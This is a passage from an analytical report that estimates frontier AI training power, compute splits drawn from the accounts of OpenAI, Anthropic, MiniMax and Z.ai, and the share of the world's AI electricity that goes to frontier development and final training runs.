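Runs cannot keep getting longer at this pace, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a company does better to start later with better ones than to train for too long. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. EPRI assumes that each year run length will grow by only 10% to 20% and efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% (the higher figure includes a move to 8-bit training). On these assumptions, the power needed for a run would multiply by 2.2 to 2.9 each year, rising from a trend value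 of about 80 megawatts at the start of 2025 to 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

The energy used by each of those runs is its average power draw, which is three quarters of peak, multiplied by its length. EPRI gives a run length of 200 days for 2030, with 15% annual growth, which implies about 150 days in 2028.

| Year | Peak power of the largest run | Length | Electricity |
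|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (Grok 4) | 0.15–0.3 GW | 73–146 days | 0.3–0.45 TWh |
| 2028 | 1–2 GW | 150 days | 3–5 TWh |
| 2030 | 4–16 GW | 200 days | 14–58 TWh |

In 2030, one run would use between 3% and 12% of the electricity that the IEA's projections imply for AI-focused data centers. The top of that range, a 16-gigawatt run, is hard to believe because five developers training at that power would use nearly 290 terawatt-hours, more than half of the projected total for AI. Epoch AI says the supply of so much power is uncertain, and only the lower end fits the plans companies have announced. A separate Epoch AI projection, based on the power of the largest AI supercomputers, reaches 9 gigawatts in 2030. For a single run, 4 to 9 gigawatts is the more useful planning range.

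The forecast's weakest assumption is that computing will keep growing more than fourfold a year. EPRI notes that a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 at that rate. If runs stop getting longer, companies may buy chips faster, as the forecast assumes, or accept slower growth. Better training methods could also reduce the need for computing. They have improved about threefold a year for a decade, but this hasn't slowed the growth in computing because companies used the efficiency gains to train better models.

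### The forecast against 2026

The highest documented power draw for a training run has barely risen in the almost two years since the forecast's starting point. Poleg reports in *Frontier training power draw* that the largest run in Epoch AI's data drew a little over 100 megawatts as of August 2026. But the data include only runs whose power someone can estimate, and companies disclose less than they used to, so larger runs may be missing.

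OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell NVLink72 devices, according to *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), an article on the Chinese gaming-news site 3DM. Strictly, an NVLink72 is a rack of 72 chips, so 100,000 of them would contain 7.2 million chips and draw at least 14 gigawatts, about half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Brockman must therefore have meant 100,000 chips.

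EPRI's figures for this generation suggest 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip, depending on how much of the site they include. At that rate, training GPT-6 would have drawn 200 to 300 megawatts at its peak. The forecast's growth rates imply 260 to 400 megawatts for the middle of 2026, so GPT-6 is at the low end of that range or slightly below it. If the run lasted 100 days, it used 360 to 540 gigawatt-hours, about as much as Grok 4, and performed perhaps 8 × 10^26 operations.

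Nvidia's Jensen Huang has suggested that the next run could use 400,000 chips. That would take 0.8 to 1.2 gigawatts, which would match the forecast for 2028, but Nvidia sells the chips, so Huang has an incentive to predict large orders.

The largest AI data center had about 1,037 megawatts of computer power in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A company that devoted the whole site to training one model could already reach the bottom of the 1 to 2 gigawatt range forecast for 2028. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest site would reach 2.7 gigawatts by early 2028, so the forecast looks attainable. EPRI also reports a prediction by Anthropic that frontier runs would need 5 gigawatts by 2027. That date looks much too early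 unless companies join several sites.

Reinforcement learning could push energy above EPRI's forecast even if peak power stays within it, because EPRI assumes that utilization will not change. If reinforcement learning grew from a negligible share of a run's operations to a fifth, and ran at 10% utilization, the average operation would use 60% more electricity, enough to cancel more than a year of improvement in chip efficiency. Much of that extra load might fall outside the main training site, because the chips that generate attempts exchange less data with one another, so a company can place them elsewhere.

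## Dividing a company's computing between development and serving

A frontier developer's accounts are better evidence of how it uses its computing than a world average, because the company pays for all of that computing and must record the expense under some heading. Research and development (R&D) includes development compute and researchers' pay. Cost of revenue includes the computing that serves paying customers, plus items such as customer support and a partner's cut of sales. A company can also book the computing for its free users under sales and marketing, treating the free service as advertising. Comparing total R&D with total cost of revenue therefore gives a poor estimate of development's share of computing, even when both figures are accurate.

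### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it gave investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The company put training at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion (often rounded to $2 billion) and research computing at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024. It then added research to training, because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates the two. Development comes to $5 billion, or 74% of the total. This share depends little on the two-year assumption, since it would be 77% if the research cost were spread over three years and 69% if it were not spread at all.

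Audited accounts that surfaced in 2026 support the inference figure. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2024 was $2.65 billion. According to Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would normally be counted in cost of revenue. On revenue of $3.7 billion, Microsoft's share would be $0.74 billion. That leaves $1.9 billion for serving and everything else, close to the reported $1.8 billion for inference.

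That figure may not include inference for free users. Journalists had reported that OpenAI spent $300 million on sales and marketing in 2024, but the audited figure is $1.11 billion. Sevilla and colleagues noticed a similar jump in the 2025 figures and concluded that the larger numbers include inference for free users. If the whole $0.8 billion difference in 2024 was for free users' inference, OpenAI spent $2.6 billion on serving that year, and development's share was 66%.

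The accounts also omit inference that other companies pay for. In 2024, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models at its own expense for products such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks this use was significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own inference. If it was half as large, development took 65% of all the computing used for OpenAI's models instead of 74%. The omission affects estimates of the whole industry's electricity use, but not estimates of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* excludes inference hosted by the big cloud companies from OpenAI's total, and Epoch AI may later track it as a separate category.

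OpenAI's split was closer to even in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that inference cost $8.8 billion, based on revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33%. They take this to be about 40% of the company's computing, which would put development at $13.2 billion. Epoch AI, however, describes OpenAI's planned $50 billion of computing in 2026 as roughly triple the 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, and inference would be about 53% of it.

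The audited accounts support the first version. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training models. Inference cost $8.8 billion, so that payment alone puts development at 55% of the combined total, and OpenAI also rented computing from other suppliers. Tolomia (2026) notes in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* that the Financial Times verified the documents. This evidence best supports a development share of 55% to 60%.

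The split depends heavily on where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users, who accounted for nearly half of its inference. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that serving paying users cost $4.5 billion, which leaves around $4 billion for free users. The audited cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, too little to include both, but the $4.5 billion for paying users and Microsoft's $2.6 billion cut would nearly account for it. If the cost of free users were instead recorded under sales and marketing, which totaled $5.73 billion, about $1.7 billion would remain for actual marketing, which is believable.

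It is more likely that cost of revenue covers only paying users and that sales and marketing covers free ones, which puts development's share at 60%. An analyst who overlooked the marketing line would then count only $4.5 billion of serving and get 75%. But OpenAI paid Microsoft only $0.53 billion under sales and marketing, so on this reading other cloud companies would have had to run most of the free service. If cost of revenue instead covers every user, serving cost about $5 billion and development's share was around 70%.

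### Anthropic before and after its prospectus

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI used to estimate how the company divided its computing spending. The company expected $4.5 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 40%, which implies a cost of revenue of $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI treats all of that as spending on computing for inference. On these figures, development's share of computing spending is 60%. The actual share was probably somewhat higher, because cost of revenue usually includes expenses other than computing.

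Anthropic reported $8.945 billion of "compute and infrastructure" expense for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, in the prospectus it filed that October to sell shares to the public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the expense went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The total is exact, but the share is an estimate because a company whose chips switch between jobs has to choose a rule for dividing the expense, and a different rule would give a different share.

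If all computing that did not serve customers went to development, development took more than two thirds of the computing bill, or at least $6 billion in six months. But "customers" may mean only those who pay. If paying customers took just under a third and R&D just over half, free users could account for the remaining sixth. Any figure for development drawn from the prospectus therefore depends on whether its definition of cost of revenue includes free use.

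Sales through cloud partners add a second complication. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the partner's share as a sales and marketing expense, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which the consultancy Futurum Group wrote before the public filing. If some of that share pays for the machines that run Claude, Anthropic's model, then the marketing line again includes part of the cost of serving.

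The figures for the two years are hard to compare. Supposed inference costs were 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, while computing for customers cost less than 18 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026. Higher prices and more efficient serving could explain much of that fall, but a change in what the figure includes probably explains some of it. The rise in Anthropic's development share from 60% to about two thirds may therefore be smaller than it looks, or may not have happened.

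### MiniMax and Z.ai

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses are easier to read than the American accounts because they list computing separately. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year.

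| Company | Period | Development compute | Inference for users | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8–2.6 billion | 66–74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $10.6–13.2 billion | $8.8 billion | 55–60% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | More than half of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | Probably 60–70% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
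| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two Chinese companies used such large shares of their computing for development mainly because they had few sales ($53 million and $27 million in these periods) but were building models to compete with much larger rivals. They also publish models that anyone can download, so some of the serving happens on other people's computers. Neither company is a good guide to OpenAI's split.

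### Final training runs as a share of development

Since MiniMax and Z.ai publish most of their models, outsiders can estimate what each one cost to train and compare the sum with the total in the company's prospectus. Denain and Wu did this and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final training runs accounted for about $480 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in R&D compute spending (9.6%), $32 million of MiniMax's $141 million (22.6%) and $27 million of Z.ai's $216 million (12.3%). The pooled share is 10%, but it mostly reflects OpenAI, which spent far more than the other two.

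For most models, the researchers calculated chip-hours from the number of operations and multiplied them by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, they estimated chip-hours from the cluster instead, because they knew more about it than about the number of operations. They assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million, or four fifths of OpenAI's spending on final runs. The extremes are $130 million and $1.2 billion, so the OpenAI percentage depends mostly on an uncertain estimate of one model's cluster.

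A company pays for a model's development before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compare spending in each period with models released in a period ending one quarter later. They compare OpenAI's spending in 2024 with models released up to the end of March 2025, which includes GPT-4.5, probably trained from May to September 2024. They match MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025. The lag matters when budgets are growing quickly. If a company's spending triples every year, moving the window by one quarter changes the total by about 30%.

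The error bars come from a simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw picked one utilization and one rental price and applied them to all of a company's models, because errors in separate values for each model would partly cancel out and make the result look too precise. Uncertainty in utilization and price alone puts the 90% interval at about half to twice the central estimate. The operation counts add more uncertainty, above all for Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is too low, because it excludes the cost of Hailuo's final training runs but keeps the rest of Hailuo's development cost in the total.

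The spending totals used to calculate the Chinese companies' shares may be too low, which would make the shares too high. MiniMax's $141 million should cover four quarters, but the prospectus figures that Epoch AI collected give $142 million for just the last three. If MiniMax spent half as much in the remaining quarter as in an average quarter of 2025, its share drops from 22.6% to about 19%. Z.ai's totals imply that its spending rose from $33 million in the second half of 2024 to $183 million in the next six months, a suspiciously large jump. If the earlier figure were half the later one, Z.ai's share would be just under 10%. Z.ai's disclosed total also covers only fees to outside suppliers, not hardware that the company owns or leases.

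In theory, companies behind the frontier should have higher shares than OpenAI, because they can skip many failed experiments by learning from published work or training on the leaders' outputs. MiniMax fits this theory, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. As Denain and Wu say, three companies are too few to settle the question.

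All these shares are shares of spending. Chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Final runs therefore have a larger share of operations than of spending. Their share of electricity is between the two, because idle chips still draw some power. If chips average 75% of peak power in final runs and 60% in the rest of development, final runs that take 10% of spending use 12% of the electricity.

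xAI may have devoted more of its computing to final runs. The 246 to 351 million chip-hours estimated for Grok 4 equal 14% to 20% of a full year on all 200,000 of its H100s, including any hours spent on serving. For a frontier developer, 10% of development compute is a reasonable central value for final runs, but the range has to be wide, from 5% to 25%.

### Development work that consists of inference

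Accountants classify computing by its purpose, while engineers often classify it by the operation the chips perform. The two methods used to give similar results, because developing a model mostly meant adjusting its parameters. They now give different results because several parts of development consist largely of inference, including reinforcement learning, data preparation, and the work of AI agents that plan experiments, write the code and read the results.

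*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), an appendix to the AI 2027 scenario, predicted how the leading company would divide its computing in 2027. The table sorts this prediction both ways to show how much the answers can differ. It uses the low end of Dean's 5% to 10% range for research agents and assumes that half of the chip time in training runs goes into generating attempts.

| Use | Share of computing | By purpose | By operation |
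|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 35% | Development | Training |
| Training runs | 20% | Development | Half training, half inference |
| Synthetic data | 20% | Development | Inference |
| Research agents | 5% | Development | Inference |
| Outside users | 20% | Serving | Inference |

This company's computing is 80% development when classified by purpose and 55% inference when classified by operation. The inference share would be higher still if the experiments include reinforcement learning, as many now do. It is therefore accurate to say either that most of the company's computing goes to building models or that more of it goes to inference than to training. Dean's shares depend on the very rapid progress in the scenario, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

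Research agents are the newest and fastest-growing part of this. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI values that use at the prices customers pay, which include OpenAI's profit, so the computing costs OpenAI less than those figures. Growth at that rate cannot last long, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply the total by 4,096. But even a few more doublings would turn a small item into a large one. The accounts would record it as R&D, although the chips do the same work when they serve a paying programmer.

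Some uses of agents are neither development nor serving, such as when an engineer asks an agent to repair a chatbot's billing page. Companies probably count much of this product work as R&D, which makes R&D compute slightly larger than the compute used to develop models.

An estimate of a training cap's effect should start by dividing computing by its purpose, because the cap would restrict what companies may build. The type of operation also matters when converting chip-hours into electricity, because chips can draw less power when they generate text.

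### Which way the split is moving

Development's share of OpenAI's computing fell from about 70% in 2024 to between 55% and 60% in 2025. Anthropic's development share appears to have risen slightly in 2026. Both companies' total computing budgets are growing so fast that development spending can rise sharply even as its share falls. OpenAI's spending on development computing at least doubled in the year its share fell.

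Demand from users should push both companies toward serving. Epoch AI estimates in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. A company short of chips can raise its prices, buy more capacity, take chips from its researchers, or get more out of each chip. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so serving more tokens does not require a proportional increase in hardware.

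Anthropic's computing costs rose by 77% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while its revenue rose by 47%, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Applying those growth rates to the first-half total gives a third-quarter bill of about $9.8 billion, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion. If serving costs per dollar of revenue stayed at the highest level consistent with the first-half figures, serving took about $3.1 billion, or just under a third of the bill. On that assumption, the growth in customers did not leave less computing for development. The assumption is uncertain because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing that quarter. If it did so mainly to keep up with customers, serving's share rose.

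Dean expected outside users to account for only 20% of the leading company's computing by the end of 2027. Their share is closer to that at Anthropic (less than a third) than at OpenAI (40% or more), but a year earlier the two companies looked similar. The common claim that AI is "shifting to inference" is better supported when computing is classified by operation (training or inference) than by purpose (development or serving), because reinforcement learning, synthetic data and agents all add inference to development.

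The accounts support an estimate that development takes 60% of frontier developers' computing in 2025 and 2026, with a range of 50% to 70%. If final training runs take 10% of development computing, they use 6% of a developer's total. Multiplying the low ends of both ranges gives about 3%, and multiplying the high ends gives about 18%.

### Why dollars are a poor measure of electricity

An H100 costs about $2 an hour to rent and uses about 1.28 kilowatt-hours per hour while training a model, including its server and the facility overhead. A billion dollars therefore pays for 500 million chip-hours, which use 0.64 terawatt-hours. At that rate, OpenAI's $5 billion of development compute in 2024 would have used 3.2 terawatt-hours, its $1.8 billion of inference about 1.2, and the GPT-4.5 training run 0.24. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for 9 cents of the $2. Computing bills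 mainly reflect chip prices and suppliers' profits, so they can change a lot while electricity use stays the same.

The rental price alone makes the result uncertain by a factor of two. A billion dollars corresponds to 0.85 terawatt-hours at $1.50 an hour and 0.43 at $3. Dean estimated from OpenAI's reported costs that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024, which would use about 2.8 terawatt-hours. The calculation above, which also starts from reports of OpenAI's spending, gives 4.4 terawatt-hours for the same year. The two estimates would match if OpenAI paid about $3.10 an hour.

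OpenAI's disclosed data center capacity, 1.9 gigawatts according to Epoch AI, allows a partial check for 2025. If capacity tripled during the year, as spending did, and the machines drew three quarters of their maximum power, OpenAI used about 8 terawatt-hours. Converting a budget of $17 billion at 0.64 terawatt-hours per billion dollars gives nearly 11. The dollar method is therefore about a third too high here. That is reasonably close for such a crude calculation, but an error of that size at several companies would be as large as the whole effect of some training caps.

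Prices also change from one quarter to the next. The short-term computing that Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 cost much more than computing under its long-term contracts. If it cost twice as much, the $5 billion spent on it bought only as much computing as $2.5 billion would have under contract. If Anthropic also bought no short-term computing in the second quarter, its total computing would have grown by 32% while its bill grew by 77%. Using the bill to estimate growth in electricity use would then give more than twice the true figure.

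Over several years, the error goes in the other direction. In Dean's forecast, the cost of computing equal to one H100 falls from $40,000 in 2024 to $20,000 in 2026, while the power it needs falls only from 1,000 watts to 700. Each dollar spent in 2026 therefore adds 40% more electrical load than in 2024, so a conversion factor that was right for 2024 would understate electricity use in 2026.

Accounting rules can place a computing cost in a different year from the electricity use. For example, only half of the assumed $2 billion for OpenAI's research computing appeared as an expense in 2024, although the chips drew power that year. Anthropic used to buy computing mostly as a service and record the expense as capacity became available. It now leases more of its equipment directly, and the rules treat such leases more like an investment, with the cost spread over time. Payments also begin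 when the equipment arrives, whether or not anyone is using it. Strauss and O'Reilly criticize the prospectus for omitting how much of the contracted capacity is in use and how many tokens customers buy, which an energy analyst would also need to know.

The ratio of development to serving is more reliable than the totals because some of these errors affect both sides equally, but two do not. First, serving chips are less busy at some hours, so a dollar spent on serving may use less electricity. If development chips average 75% of their maximum power and serving chips 60%, a 60% development share of spending becomes 65% of the electricity. Second, companies may serve users on cheaper chips, which would lower development's share. In 2024 Google paid about $22,000 per H100-equivalent because it designs its own chips, while other large buyers paid $36,000 to $39,000. If a company served users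 on chips as cheap as Google's, used the more expensive chips for development, and both drew the same power per unit of computing, development's share of the electricity would fall from 60% to 47%. With both corrections it would be 53%.

Some of these corrections raise the share and others lower it, and no company publishes enough data to measure them, so the 60% share of spending can also be used for electricity, with the same range of 50% to 70%. The total it applies to should come from chip counts or power capacity where available.

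## Estimating the share of world AI power that goes to frontier training

The five AI developers with the most computing at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Multiplying their share of the world's AI computing by the fraction they use for development gives the share that goes to frontier development. Multiplying that by the fraction of development computing used for final training runs gives the share that goes to those runs.

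| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used by the five developers | 6.1 million H100-equivalents | 5.2–7.5 million |
| AI chips in operation worldwide | 16 million H100-equivalents | 12–20 million |
| Five developers' share of world AI computing | 38% | 36–47% |
| Development as a share of their computing | 60% | 50–67% |
| **Frontier development as a share of world AI computing** | **23%** | **19–26%** |
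| Final runs as a share of development | 10% | 10–23% |
| **Final runs as a share of world AI computing** | **2.3%** | **2–6%** |

The two ranges in bold are narrower than the real uncertainty because they are calculated with the developers' share fixed at 38%. The 50% to 67% for development comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts. Denain and Wu found the 10% to 23% range for final runs across three companies.

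An H100-equivalent is a unit of peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for the H100, so one Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory and networking, which also affect how much useful work a chip does.

### What the five developers use

| Developer | End of 2024 (millions) | End of 2025 (millions) | 90% range for 2025 |
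|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 1.46 | 6.13 | about 5.2–7.5 |

All figures except the totals are Epoch AI estimates in H100-equivalents. The low ends for 2025 add up to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million, but the true total would be at one of those extremes only if all five estimates were wrong in the same direction. The range of 5.2 to 7.5 million assumes that the errors are independent.

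OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company published its capacity: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. For example, if OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when H100s made up 60% of the power capacity of the chips Nvidia sold and older A100s made up 40%, Epoch AI would count 60 megawatts of H100s. Each H100 needs 1,275 watts including its share of the server, and about 1,450 with networking, so 60 megawatts would power about 41,000 of them.

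OpenAI did not specify whether its gigawatt figures cover only the computers or whole sites, including cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the first reading. The second could lower the 2025 estimate to just over 1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's cloud spending supports the higher estimate. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. The two methods agree less closely for 2024, when spending implies 0.51 million and power implies 0.38 million.

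Anthropic has not published its power capacity. Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because a competitor's estimate is weak evidence, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also assumes that about half of the power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver roughly a quarter less computing per megawatt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity by only 15%.

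Spending data cast more doubt on the Anthropic estimate. The company's 2025 cloud bill was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo puts its power at nearly three quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. If Anthropic had only 42% of OpenAI's computing, its total would be 0.73 million, and the five developers' share of the world's computing would fall from 38% to 35%.

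The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX, now a public company, has disclosed the number of chips at its two large sites near Memphis. Epoch AI adds a small allowance for rented computing.

The figures for DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, mainly for business customers who use Google's Gemini models, and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share is therefore 46% of the running total, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

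Both percentages are largely guesses. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes roughly 40% of Google's computing to DeepMind's training alone. With serving included, DeepMind's total would be above Epoch AI's central estimate.

Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of its own in operation, and Epoch AI attributes 52% of them, plus a little rented capacity, to Meta's frontier laboratory. The rest mostly runs recommender systems. Epoch AI calls its range for this split "pretty rough". In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but it changed course that summer and hired aggressively for frontier AI.

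There is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI account for 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 22% of the world's computing. The other 16 percentage points of the 38% depend on how Google and Meta allocate their chips internally.

### How many AI chips were running

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all were in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that installation takes three months, which leaves 16 million in operation. A six-month delay would leave 12 million, and no delay would leave 20 million. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. But chipmakers sometimes record a sale when the chips reach a server manufacturer, well before a data center receives them, so three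 months is a sensible central assumption.

Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million gives a share of 51%, and dividing it by 20 million gives 31%. That range is too wide because Google and Meta have to install their chips too, so the installation delay also affects the developers' total. With a two-quarter delay, the estimates fall to about 1.3 million for DeepMind and 0.8 million for Meta, and the five developers' total falls to 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. With no delay, their total rises to 7.1 million, or 36% of 20 million.

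Other published world totals differ mainly in their cutoff dates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Its growth rate of 3.3-fold a year is the same as in an early version of Epoch AI's sales data, so its total probably comes from that data before the figures for the last quarter of 2025 were complete. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts sales at roughly 20 million physical chips. This matches the number of H100-equivalents only by coincidence, because the newest chips count as more than one H100 and many older ones as much less than one.

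The sales data cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They omit small manufacturers, Meta's own chips and most chips made before 2022, and they don't subtract retired chips. These errors are minor because chips sold in 2024 and 2025 make up most of the stock.

### Who uses the other 62%

About 9.9 million H100-equivalents were running for someone other than the five developers. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 1.8 million of them and Meta for 0.8 million. Google's share includes chips it rents to cloud customers such as Anthropic, so the estimates count some of those chips twice.

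According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, around 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 went to China, which suggests another 1.6 million. Microsoft may have used up to 0.4 million to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. That leaves about 5 million for everyone else. Epoch AI's list of likely users includes smaller language-model companies, businesses that run freely downloadable models, and developers of systems for images, biology and robotics.

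Two of these groups could raise the frontier developers' share of the world's AI computing. An international cap would presumably cover Chinese frontier developers, which Epoch AI does not yet track. If they used half of China's AI computing, the frontier developers' share would be 43% instead of 38%, and frontier development would use 26% of the world's AI computing instead of 23%. Counting Microsoft's chips as OpenAI's would add up to three percentage points to the five developers' share, but it would not raise the share used for development, because all of that computing serves users.

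Ownership of AI chips is a poor measure of who uses them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Using that figure as the frontier share would nearly double the estimate.

### From chips to electricity

The five developers' sites could draw about 8 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.95 gigawatts for OpenAI's computers and 1.4 for Anthropic's. Converting the other three developers' computing capacity into power adds an estimated 3.3 gigawatts, assuming about 1,009 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Google's own chips and about 945 for a typical mix of Nvidia chips. The computers total 6.6 gigawatts, and multiplying by 1.2 to account for facility overhead gives about 8.

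Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, nearly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to include servers, networking and cooling. In Epoch AI's sales table, the chips sold by September, which are roughly those in operation in December, have a combined rating of 10.9 gigawatts, or 27 gigawatts after multiplying by 2.5. *AI Chip Sales* uses a factor of roughly two instead, which gives 22 gigawatts. At the midpoint of 24.5 gigawatts, the five developers had a third of the world's AI power capacity, compared with 38% of its computing capacity.

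Frontier developers' share of power is smaller than their share of computing because their chips are more efficient than average. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, has a rated power of 400 watts but only 15% of an H100's speed. By September 2025, H20s made up more than 5% of the rated power of all AI chips sold but little more than 1% of the computing capacity.

Epoch AI does not model how heavily the chips are used. If the chips average 70% of maximum power across all uses, a little below the 75% typical of training, the five developers use 5.6 gigawatts, or 49 terawatt-hours a year.

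| At the pace of late 2025 | Frontier development | Final runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 3.4 GW | 0.34 GW |
| Electricity per year | 29 TWh | 2.9 TWh |
| Share of AI-focused data centers (155 TWh) | 19% | 1.9% |
| Share of all data centers (485 TWh) | 6% | 0.6% |
| Share of world electricity consumption (28,600 TWh) | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The estimate for final runs equals six to nine runs the size of Grok 4's in a year, which is plausible for five companies that each release several models. The estimate for frontier development, 29 terawatt-hours, is also less than half of the 62 to 82 terawatt-hours that all companies would use to train all kinds of models if training took 40% to 53% of AI electricity.

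These percentages compare the pace of December 2025 with totals for the whole year. The five developers' capacity nearly tripled during 2025, from about 2.8 to 8 gigawatts, and averaged around 5. Their development therefore used about 18 terawatt-hours that year.

The same method gives about 100 terawatt-hours for all the world's AI chips in 2025, well below the IEA's 155. The IEA's figure is higher partly because it covers whole buildings, and it may also assume that the machines run at a higher load. Raising the estimate for frontier development by the same ratio gives 29 terawatt-hours for the calendar year. The 29 in the table therefore describes the pace at the end of 2025 well, but it is at the top of the range of 18 to 29 for the whole year.

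### Which input matters most

The table below changes one input at a time. Its electricity columns start from the five developers' 8 gigawatts, so they do not depend on the IEA's total.

| Input | Values tried | Development's share of AI computing | Development, TWh a year | Final runs, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | – | 23% | 29 | 2.9 |
| Five developers' computing | 5.2–7.5 million | 20–28% | 25–36 | 2.5–3.6 |
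| World chips in operation | 12–20 million | 28–21% | 27–34 | 2.7–3.4 |
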